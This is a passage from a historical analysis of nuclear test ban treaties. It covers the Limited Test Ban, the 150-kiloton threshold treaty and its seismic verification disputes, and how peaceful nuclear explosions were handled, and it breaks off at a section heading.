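Very little of this testing was done to keep old weapons working. The Pentagon told Muskie's subcommittee that it had needed nuclear tests to correct faults in stockpiled warheads in only five principal cases since the mid-1950s.

Some safeguards weakened sooner than others. Keeping crews and equipment ready for atmospheric tests was expensive, and underground work made such tests less necessary. President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability" in January 1976, and in 1993 Congress barred any spending on it. The promise of underground testing lasted longer. In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs were still citing the LTBT safeguards when they pressed for an aggressive underground programme. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to continue testing since well before the treaty, so the safeguards did not create that demand, but they did give the Chiefs a president's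 written commitment to cite against any later proposal to stop.

### Did the treaty remove the pressure for a complete ban?

According to a 1971 Senate staff report, testing "virtually disappeared as a public issue" after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kimball and Boese agree that the treaty's success in reducing fallout weakened public pressure for a complete ban, and they add that governments also put less effort into pursuing one.

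Testing probably faded from public debate because it moved underground. When tests were in the atmosphere, families could follow the danger in their own food and children. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2017) describes the Baby Tooth Survey, which found markedly more strontium-90 in children born after the large tests. Tests in sealed shafts in Nevada gave most people nothing to measure. Multi-megaton underground tests in Alaska and the Soviet Arctic brought the subject back into public debate around 1971.

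Meanwhile the technical case against a complete ban had weakened. Muskie told the Senate in 1973 that seismologists could now reliably distinguish explosions of a few kilotons from earthquakes. Yet the United States still demanded on-site inspections, as it had in 1963, and had been cutting its funding for seismic research since 1969. The staff report even argued that stopping would favour the United States, which by the report's count had tested about four times as often as the Soviet Union since the treaty. (SIPRI's later figures put the ratio nearer three to one.) Better instruments and an apparent American lead did not bring about serious negotiations. A lack of public pressure could explain this, but so could the military's desire to keep testing.

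Alva Myrdal, a Swedish diplomat who spent more than a decade at the Geneva disarmament talks, was more critical. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that the two superpowers negotiated partial measures for show while continuing their arms race. The numbers after 1963 fit her charge well. So do the safeguards, since the American government promised its generals more weapons work in the same weeks that it presented the treaty as a step towards peace. But the numbers and safeguards do not prove bad faith. Kennedy had been willing to accept a complete ban with five or six inspections, and he gave the Joint Chiefs their programme because he needed votes.

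The historian Vojtech Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asked whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, the general easing of relations between East and West. The Moscow talks offer some support for that idea, because Harriman would not commit to Khrushchev's non-aggression pact. But even if a broader political settlement was possible in 1963, a complete test ban may not have been, since Khrushchev refused inspections and the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban without them.

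There is also reason to doubt that the lost pressure would have produced a complete ban. Much of it was opposition to fallout, which governments could satisfy by moving tests underground. Many governments objected to France's atmospheric tests, and after 1974 France tested only underground, carrying out 141 tests there by the end of 1992. But protest against fallout had helped bring about the 1958 moratorium, which also covered underground tests. Such protest could therefore lead to a halt to all testing when no partial agreement was available.

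### What the treaty may have made easier

Defenders of the LTBT point first to the reduction in fallout, which was a benefit in itself, and then to the promise in the treaty's preamble to keep negotiating for a complete ban. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) repeated that promise. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the five countries that had already tested them could join and keep theirs.

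The NPT's preamble recalls the 1963 pledge to seek an end to all test explosions. Its Article VI requires the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article VI does not mention testing, and Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine *Asterisk* that it sets no timeline. But many countries without nuclear weapons came to see a test ban as the obvious measure of whether the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain. By 1971, according to the Senate staff report, many delegations in Geneva were growing impatient, and Canada had openly broken with the United States over American insistence on inspections. The promise was still useful to the countries without nuclear weapons in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend the NPT.

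A U.S. Senate resolution introduced in 1973 began by citing the commitments of 1963 and 1968, then called on the president to promote negotiations for a complete test ban.

The LTBT may also have helped to produce the NPT. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits it with opening a new era of superpower cooperation, and quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the LTBT did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The spread was far smaller than Kennedy feared. Robichaud explains this mainly by security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and a growing norm against the bomb, most of which came after the LTBT. The LTBT also let new nuclear powers test legally underground. India, which had joined the LTBT but not the NPT, conducted its first test underground in 1974.

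### How to tell whether it helped or delayed

If the LTBT delayed a complete ban, it did so after July 1963, because neither side would then accept the other's terms for one. The best evidence of such a delay would be records from Washington or Moscow showing that officials considered a complete ban and dropped it because the public no longer demanded one. Polls and letters to Congress would also help if they distinguished objections to underground tests from objections to fallout. If few people had ever objected to underground tests, the treaty removed little public pressure that could have stopped them.

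If protest against testing collapsed in the autumn of 1963, the treaty is the likely cause. If it faded in 1965 and 1966, the Vietnam War is also a plausible cause, because opposition to the war drew on many of the same activists.

Evidence that the LTBT helped bring about the NPT would be records from the NPT talks of governments that agreed to give up nuclear weapons partly because of the test-ban promise, or of American and Soviet negotiators who relied on arrangements they had first made in 1963. The NPT's preamble shows only that its drafters remembered the earlier pledge.

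For the first ten years, the evidence that the limited ban delayed a complete one is stronger than the evidence that it helped bring one about. The Joint Chiefs had a presidential promise of continued testing, and the laboratories had a programme that produced better warheads every year. Supporters of a complete ban had the 1963 pledge, its repetition in the NPT and a resolution in the Senate backing their aim. Muskie, who supported that resolution, said in 1973 that none of the American commitments to a complete ban had "yet resulted in any concrete achievement".

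## How did the 150-kiloton limit work, and why did it take sixteen years to enter into force?

In July 1974, the year after Muskie's complaint, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the TTBT. It limited tests to 150 kilotons but was not the complete ban Muskie wanted. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit once it took effect on 31 March 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. For much of the time in between, American officials and scientists argued over whether the Soviet Union was cheating. The answer depended largely on how they estimated a test's yield from a seismogram.

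### Five weeks in Moscow

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in principle to ban underground tests above a size they had yet to set. Nixon was due in Moscow that summer. The National Academies explain that both sides wanted an agreement ready for the visit and knew that SALT II, their treaty on long-range nuclear forces, would not be finished in time. Nixon also wanted a success abroad as the Watergate scandal grew. A high limit could be negotiated quickly because it needed no quota of inspections and let the military and the laboratories keep most of their tests.

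Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, describes the talks in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Washington told the team to expect a few days of "technical discussions" in Moscow, but they stayed for five weeks. The two delegations held nine full meetings in the first ten days. Scientists from either side would go to a blackboard during formal sessions to argue a point, which Ifft thinks was crucial to finishing so fast. A few days after the Americans arrived, India exploded its first nuclear device and called it peaceful. The delegations could not work out how to treat peaceful explosions in time, so they left that question to a second treaty.

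The delegations left the yield limit for the summit to decide. Each had waited for the other to name a number, and the Americans disagreed among themselves. Near the end of the talks, Walter Stoessel, the ambassador who led the American team, asked every member for a recommendation. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a lower limit, and the Defense Department wanted a higher one.

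*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, reports that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, but Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side could respond, Kissinger learned overnight that James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, insisted on at least 150, so he raised the American proposal.

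Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from outside the Soviet Union, so the need for verification does not explain the choice of 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the most likely reason was that this limit interfered least with the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas, and a multi-megaton test in Alaska had caused a public outcry, but the Soviet Union could still test very large weapons on the remote Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. For the United States, the limit therefore mostly ruled out tests that it could no longer easily conduct.

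### Did the limit constrain anyone?

Ifft calls 150 kilotons "a real constraint" because both countries had conducted many larger tests shortly before it took effect. For 1972 to 1976, he counts at least 24 Soviet tests above the limit, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons, and at least 13 American ones. But his American count includes Cannikin, a large test in Alaska that he dates to 1971, so the figure for those years should be at least 12.

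These tests also show why the limit constrained both sides less than it might have. The treaty gave them 21 months before the limit applied, and they used the time to test the large warheads they expected to need. In 1987 the director of the Livermore laboratory told senators that high-yield tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He said that American analysts normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* supports that assumption. It identifies six explosions of about 500 kilotons, several of which seem to have been tests of warheads for major weapons that entered service in the late 1970s.

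Designers could also test a large weapon at reduced yield. In most modern warheads, a first stage, called the primary, sets off a second stage that releases most of the energy. A laboratory can set off the primary at full strength with less fuel in the second stage, then calculate how the complete weapon would perform. This technique was older than the treaty. American analysts judged that the 57-megaton Soviet test in 1961 was a reduced version of a 100-megaton bomb. Designers are less certain of a weapon's performance when they never see the full explosion, but better methods of calculation reduced that uncertainty after 1974. Missiles were also becoming more accurate, so they could destroy protected targets with smaller warheads.

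Between the start of the 150-kiloton limit and ratification, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the test-ban treaties had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs. But the limit did rule out full-yield tests of any new large warhead, as well as very large underground explosions to find out how well missile silos would survive an attack. Some advocates of a complete ban therefore went too far when they said the limit was so high that it was meaningless, though they were closer to the truth than the sceptics of arms control who complained that it would freeze a Soviet advantage in very large warheads.

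### From a seismogram to kilotons

A 150-kiloton explosion is easy to detect and to distinguish from an earthquake, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*.

Analysts mainly used P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass and reach a seismometer first. They measured the largest swing in the first few seconds of the record and divided it by the time the wave took to complete one cycle. They then took the logarithm and added a correction for distance. The average over many stations gave the explosion's magnitude, m. A second formula relates magnitude to yield:

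m = a + b log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. Seismologists find a and b by fitting the formula to past explosions whose yields they know. They can then turn it around to estimate an unknown yield:

Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

The values of a and b differ from one test site to another. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give two published curves for well-contained explosions in favourable rock. For Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. For Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. Suppose a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 6.1:

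- On the Nevada curve, log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, which gives about 490 kilotons.
- On the Semipalatinsk curve, log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.20, which gives about 160 kilotons.

The test's yield appears to be more than three times the limit with the wrong curve, but with the right one it is so close to the limit that the difference could be measurement error.

The curves differ mainly because of the rock deep under each site. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The ground beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion registers about 0.4 to 0.5 magnitude units higher there. Seismologists call this difference the bias.

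Small errors in magnitude matter because the scale is logarithmic. On the Semipalatinsk curve, an error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about 36 percent. Varying conditions within a single test area can cause an error that large. Ringdal (1989) compared seismic signals with yields that Soviet scientists had published. After allowing for yield, he found that two explosions at opposite ends of the Shagan River area of Semipalatinsk differed by 0.13 in magnitude, which is enough to change a yield estimate by about half.

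The curve also has to match the way the magnitudes were calculated. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives another curve for Soviet tests, with a = 4.48 and b = 0.79. On that curve, a magnitude of 6.1 would mean about 112 kilotons. But the study first recalculated the magnitudes with a correction for each seismic station, so an analyst cannot safely apply its curve to magnitudes from another source. Seismologists are still working on such curves, and *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) fits a new one to the announced yields of Soviet civilian explosions.

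### How the cheating charge arose

American seismologists had reason to distrust the Nevada curve well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion, Longshot, in Alaska, and the Nevada curve gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction for bias, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

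Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units and argue for about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk. They also mention another method that gave 0.35. The table below shows the yield the Nevada curve gives for the magnitude-6.1 test when each correction is subtracted from its magnitude.

| Correction for bias | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
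| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official figure from 1977) | 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 180 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 140 kilotons |

The panel chose a low correction to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. That caution was sensible for military planning but a poor basis for an accusation, because it made legal tests near the limit look like violations. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely" to have broken the treaty, and his administration repeated the charge in later years.

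Conservative critics thought the 1977 correction was an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* points out that tests that had appeared to be 300 kilotons became legal once the Carter administration changed its assumptions, and it accuses the administration of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow. The timing does look suspicious, and a government with an arms-control policy to protect might well prefer a reassuring explanation. But Evernden and Marsh describe Defense Department research that demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, before the treaty existed.

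They also checked the size of the bias with surface waves, which hot rock in the mantle hardly weakens. For 33 Soviet tests, applying the Nevada curve to P waves gave yields three to four times those from surface waves. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree at Semipalatinsk, and measurements of P-wave speed gave the same value. Even so, Evernden and Marsh's estimates for the five largest tests since 1978 ranged from about 155 to 195 kilotons. They thought the type of rock or slight errors in the curves could explain the excess over 150 kilotons.

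Surface waves have proved a less reliable check than Evernden and Marsh believed. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, found that an explosion's depth significantly affects these waves. But they also found that a new P-wave curve for Semipalatinsk closely matched the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s, which supports using a separate curve for the Soviet site.

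British seismologists allowed more fully for the geology than their American colleagues did and estimated lower yields for Soviet tests. Ifft says these "yield wars" went on for years before the Americans accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. As far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose. It is also unclear how often the United States did so by accident.

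### What a factor of two meant

Even with the right correction for bias, individual measurements vary. In 1974 American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. At that accuracy, about 95 percent of measurements of a test of exactly 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

A Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. This was possible but misleading, because a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, according to Van der Vink and Paine. It would have the same chance of measuring above 600, and a government planning to cheat could not know which way the error would go.

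A smaller violation would be more likely to go undetected. If the errors follow the same distribution, a 200-kiloton test would appear to be 150 kilotons or less about one time in five. The chance that five such tests would all appear to be within the limit is about one in 3,000. This fits the reasoning of the Nixon and Ford administrations, which expected to detect sustained cheating and thought a single undetected violation would bring little military benefit.

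American analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). If K is 2, two methods together are accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within a factor of 1.5. Officials continued to quote the error for P waves alone.

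The Nixon and Ford administrations considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough to verify the treaty. The Reagan administration did not, although seismology had improved since. Officials disagreed about how much risk to accept, as in the earlier dispute over inspection quotas.

The two governments had also agreed in a side understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They allowed this because designers could not predict the exact yield of a test, and the laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as they could. The understanding gave no figure for "slight", so even a perfect measurement of 160 kilotons would not have proved a violation.

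### Why the treaty stayed unratified

The negotiators had expected arguments over yield, so the TTBT's protocol required each side to tell the other about the geology of its test sites, including the type of rock and the depth of the water table. Each side would also give the yields and locations of two past tests from each distinct area, so that the other's seismologists could calibrate their yield estimates. But the two sides would exchange this data only on ratification. Opponents in Washington argued that the Senate should not approve the treaty because seismologists could not measure Soviet yields well enough, even though the United States needed to ratify it to get the data that would improve those measurements.

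Domestic politics first delayed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT). The companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions was ready in May 1976, but President Ford did not want a Senate debate during his election campaign. President Carter wanted a complete ban and saw little point in spending political effort on a limit that both countries were already observing. Supporters of a complete ban also feared that senators would attach conditions that made a complete ban harder to reach. Ifft recalls that the TTBT never had much of a constituency. Supporters of testing feared it would lead to a complete ban, and many supporters of a complete ban thought it was a diversion.

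The Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing. In 1982 it decided to seek stronger verification before ratifying either treaty, but the Soviet government refused to renegotiate texts that the leaders of both countries had signed. In September 1984 Reagan proposed that each side send observers to the other's test sites to help calibrate the measurements.

By 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet testing and was pressing for a complete ban. Reagan offered to negotiate a step-by-step programme for "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing" if Gorbachev would first help solve the verification problems of the two unratified treaties. Gorbachev accepted, and talks began in November 1987.

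### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from close by. Before a test, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, shortening it from the bottom up. Instruments record the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. A larger explosion drives a faster wave through the same rock, so analysts can calculate the yield from the speed.

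The administration said this method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30 percent, for tests above 50 kilotons in rock that American testers knew well. Officials often left out the condition about the rock. The method infers the yield from the motion of the ground, as seismology does, although officials called it "direct".

Cable measurements had their own sources of error. According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. Results also depended on which part of the record the analysts used. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, one stretch of data gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. The analysts needed experience with that kind of rock to know which stretch to use.

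The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the cable would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study "flawed" but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

### The experiments of 1988

To test the cable method, each government let the other measure a nuclear explosion on its territory in the Joint Verification Experiments. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests. The data exchange planned in 1974 had finally taken place in June 1988, while both treaties were still unratified, though nothing in the treaty had prevented the two governments from doing this earlier.

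The Nevada experiment embarrassed the Americans because, according to newspaper reports, the cable measured their explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials insisted that the yield was below 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The Soviet Union had monitored Nevada continuously since 1960 from a station at Borovoye, 10,000 kilometres away, according to *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site*.

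If the yield TASS reported was correct, the highest cable reading was about 16 percent too high, well within the 30 percent margin of error the Americans claimed. The episode shows only that any method will sometimes put a legal test over the limit when the test's yield is close to the limit. The Reagan administration accepted this explanation for its own test but had been much less willing to accept it for Soviet tests.

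In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion, very close to the measurements at the site. That match could have been luck, because their method had an error factor of 1.28 even at a modest level of confidence. But readings from a seismic station in Norway also fitted the yields that Soviet scientists later published for four Soviet explosions, to within 30 percent.

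In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations. Its report to Congress said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

### The new protocols

The verification protocols of 1990 required each side to notify the other of every test. If a test was above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors. Above 50 kilotons, it could also drill a hole beside the bomb and measure the yield with its own cable. It could record specified tests at three seismic stations inside the testing country; the American stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state. The Soviet Union had now agreed to let American inspectors into its test sites, although Khrushchev had refused even one inspection in July 1963.

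The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, in a resolution that supported both continued weapons testing and negotiations for a complete ban. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, and the treaties entered into force seven weeks later. The United States had demanded the new monitoring rules, but it had no Soviet tests to monitor under them. Soviet teams monitored two American explosions before American testing stopped in 1992.

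### Was "verification first" progress or delay?

There is good evidence that some American officials wanted delay. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that people in the government who hoped to slow progress towards a complete ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues". Someone has to drill a hole and install the cable before the explosion, so the method cannot detect a secret test. Work on it also took time away from work on monitoring a complete ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they wanted an appearance of progress to draw attention away from supporters of a ban.

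The administration's treatment of seismic stations supports the same conclusion. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary stations around the Semipalatinsk site. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey set up 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

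Van der Vink and Paine, who assembled much of this evidence, conclude that the dispute was largely a delaying tactic. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the study that the administration called flawed and Paine worked for the group that installed the stations. But Gaffney did not support a test ban, and the rejection of the 12 stations still needs some explanation. The Soviet government also had reasons to accept the delay. A Soviet official told Paine that his government had avoided offending Reagan and Bush because it wanted treaties on nuclear and conventional forces. The Soviet weapons laboratories may also have welcomed a delay.

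Ifft is more positive about the work itself. The experiments gave both sides confidence in their measurements, and he recalls participants who found it life-changing to work with people they had regarded as enemies. American and Soviet officials also showed that foreign teams could work at a nuclear test site, which had seemed impossible for most of the previous 30 years. But Reagan's insistence on verification first probably did not open the Soviet Union to inspection, because Gorbachev had already let private American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986, more than a year before the official talks began.

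The work of 1987 to 1990 made real progress on monitoring, but as a step towards ending tests it fell short of what Reagan had offered. He had promised to negotiate further limits once the two treaties were ready. When Bush sent them to the Senate, his administration said it would first need to see them in operation for a period it did not define.

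## How were peaceful nuclear explosions kept from undoing the limit?

The TTBT did not cover peaceful explosions, so the PNET put the same 150-kiloton cap on them. An explosion's location determined which treaty applied, so neither side had to prove what the other had intended. This worked for a 150-kiloton limit, but a complete ban would need a different solution, because even a small peaceful explosion would break it.

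### Canals, gas fires and seismic surveys

In June 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission announced Plowshare, a programme to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. Shallow explosions throw out rock and leave craters, so a row of them might dig a harbour or a canal. A deep explosion stays underground and cracks the rock around it, which might release trapped natural gas. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. The most ambitious plan was a new sea-level canal across Central America.

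None of these ideas became a business. In December 1968, a crater test called Schooner spread radioactivity beyond the Nevada site. Officials then approved no more crater tests, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*. Three gas experiments increased production, but the gas contained tritium. By 1974 the gas work had cost about $82 million, and the U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that.

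The Soviet programme began later and grew much larger. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 explosions from 1965 to 1988 (Ifft gives 124), most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons. Geologists used 39 of them to map the deep structure of the Earth's crust with seismic waves. Another 25 made storage cavities, mainly in salt, for liquids from gas fields, and 21 were meant to raise the output of oil or gas wells. Engineers also used explosions to try to shut off five runaway gas wells and succeeded with four.

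Only ten of the Soviet explosions were for excavation, but these caused the most trouble abroad. In January 1965 engineers set off a 140-kiloton explosion under the dry bed of the Chagan river, at the edge of the Semipalatinsk test site. It left a crater 408 metres across, which filled with water. About a fifth of the explosion's radioactivity escaped into the air. The United States and Japan detected some of it over Japan, so the explosion appeared to violate the LTBT.

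Soviet planners then turned to a canal that would carry water south from the Pechora river, which flows to the Arctic, towards the Volga and the shrinking Caspian Sea. They proposed digging its central 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear explosives, fired in groups of up to 20, with each group yielding up to 3,000 kilotons. A trial with three 15-kiloton devices in 1971 produced a trench 700 metres long, but its wet sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected debris from that explosion too.

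### What a weapons programme could gain

The Atomic Energy Commission saw from the start that peaceful devices and weapons had very similar designs, so it kept Plowshare secret at first. The Department of Energy lists 15 of Plowshare's 27 tests as device-development experiments. Designers wanted explosives that produced less radioactivity, and one narrow enough to fit down a gas well. This work would have taught them about compact thermonuclear devices, whatever its purpose.

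A single explosion could also serve both peaceful and military purposes. In December 1961, several hundred people, including guests from 13 countries, gathered in New Mexico to watch Gnome, the first Plowshare test (Pell 2023, *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives*). Gnome tested the effects of an explosion in salt, which can hold a very large cavity open. Such cavities might store gas, but they might also muffle a secret weapon test. The Soviet government refused to send observers. In 1958 its chief delegate at a conference on atomic energy had called Plowshare a "cover" for continued weapon testing. The Soviet Union's own programme later included an experiment in decoupling, the use of a cavity to muffle an explosion.

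It is still hard to tell whether some Soviet explosions were peaceful or military. In 1969 and 1970 engineers set off three explosions of 31 to 84 kilotons on the Mangyshlak plateau near the Caspian Sea. Officially they were studying craters for water reservoirs, but nobody is reported to have used the craters. Unconfirmed newspaper reports later said that the military had been looking for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke, who once directed a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory, finds that explanation consistent with the history of Soviet testing. If analysts cannot settle the purpose of these explosions decades later, a treaty that depended on judging purpose would have been very hard to enforce.

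Negotiators had once hoped to solve the problem by examining the device. In the Geneva talks of 1958 to 1962, the Soviet Union proposed that a government planning a peaceful explosion hand over the blueprints and let the other side inspect the device inside and out. The United States accepted this in March 1961. According to the National Academies, Plowshare's supporters disliked the arrangement because they doubted either government would ever reveal its designs. They thought the rule would in practice stop the programme.

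### India's explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment". India had already taken part in international technical meetings on such explosions and had shown interest in using them to mine copper. It said the experiment would study how rock fractures, how the ground moves and whether the radioactivity stays contained. Governments and critics around the world protested and rejected the explanation.

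No limit on yield or location could have dealt with India's case. The United States and the Soviet Union already had proven weapons and test sites, so a small civilian explosion gave them little they could not get from an ordinary test. A country without nuclear weapons gains far more from its first explosion, because a success of any size, anywhere, proves that it can build a working device.

The NPT had tried to deal with this by forbidding its non-nuclear members to acquire any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would supply. The United States had suggested this article partly to win over India, Argentina and Brazil. India stayed out of the treaty. The United States studied several projects with other countries, but nobody carried one out.

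### Two treaties instead of one

By the time of the TTBT talks in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had swapped positions on peaceful explosions. The United States was losing interest in Plowshare and wanted the same limit for all explosions. Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation, was a prominent advocate of peaceful explosions. He wanted them either exempted or given a limit of 400 to 600 kilotons, which would have allowed the canal.

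With the summit approaching, Ifft and his colleague Norm Terrell discussed the deadlock late one night with Roland Timerbaev, Morokhov's deputy. The three agreed that two separate treaties were probably the only way to break it, although none had instructions to propose this. Ifft and Terrell went straight to the American ambassador, who agreed. Washington and Moscow both accepted the idea.

The second negotiation took 18 months. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, a 1976 briefing for allies, the two sides tried hard to find a way to allow single explosions above 150 kilotons without any benefit to weapons, but could not. The treaty therefore banned such explosions and left the question for later.

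Each government had to declare its weapon test sites. Any nuclear explosion inside one counted as a weapon test under the TTBT, and any explosion outside counted as peaceful and came under the PNET. A government gained nothing by disguising a weapon test as a civilian project, because the cap was the same under both treaties. Moving the test to a gas field would only have required it to tell the other side the explosion's purpose, date, depth and geology.

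Ifft writes that this "neatly swept aside" the question of intent, which is nearly right. The treaty's text, as reprinted by the National Academies, also forbids any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application". An agreed statement excluded development testing of nuclear explosives from the term "peaceful application", so the 15 Plowshare development tests would not have qualified. But no foreign observer would have been present to check explosions below 100 kilotons. This gap mattered little in 1976 because both governments could legally test devices of that size at their weapon test sites.

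### Group explosions and observers

Digging a canal takes many explosions at once, and this created a new problem for verification. If several devices go off close together, their seismic waves merge, and distant stations cannot measure each one. Suppose a government announced ten explosions of 100 kilotons each but fired one of 280 and nine of 80. The total would still be 1,000 kilotons, and the signals might look much the same from abroad.

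The PNET allowed such groups up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, but it required closer monitoring as the total rose. The State Department's briefing sets out the rules:

| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Use its own instruments and the data supplied; send no observers |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers to check the geology and other data, if both sides agreed they were needed |
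| Group above 150 kilotons in total | Send observers by right and measure each explosion |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons in total | Also set up local seismometers to help detect any undeclared extra explosion |

The observers would have measured how fast the shock wave spread through the rock close to each device, as in the cable method of the 1980s. These measurements would have exposed the 280-kiloton explosion in the example above.

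The rules did less to contain radioactivity. FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* gives a minimum depth for each device:

depth in metres = 30 × Y^(1/3.4)

Here Y is the planned yield in kilotons. For a device of 140 kilotons, the minimum depth is about 128 metres. The Chagan device had that yield and was buried 178 metres deep, yet its debris reached Japan. A canal builder could therefore have followed the depth rule and still broken the LTBT, which the PNET also required every explosion to comply with. Soviet negotiators had repeatedly justified the large group limit by pointing to the Pechora canal, which the Soviet Union probably could not have dug without amending the LTBT or agreeing on a looser reading of it.

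### Why unused inspection rights still mattered

The U.S. Department of State called the observer rules a "singular breakthrough in arms control" because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its territory. President Ford made the same point when he signed the treaty on 28 May 1976, according to the department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet government had accepted foreign teams with their own instruments, and the two sides had written detailed procedures for the teams' work.

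The concession was narrower than the one Kennedy had sought. The PNET's observers would have attended explosions that the host had announced, whereas Kennedy's inspectors would have visited places where a secret test might have occurred. The Soviet government could also avoid observers by keeping its explosions small, and neither side ever carried out one large enough to require them. The 1990 protocols lowered the threshold for inspections, but by then the Soviet Union had conducted its last peaceful explosion.

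### How the exemption ended

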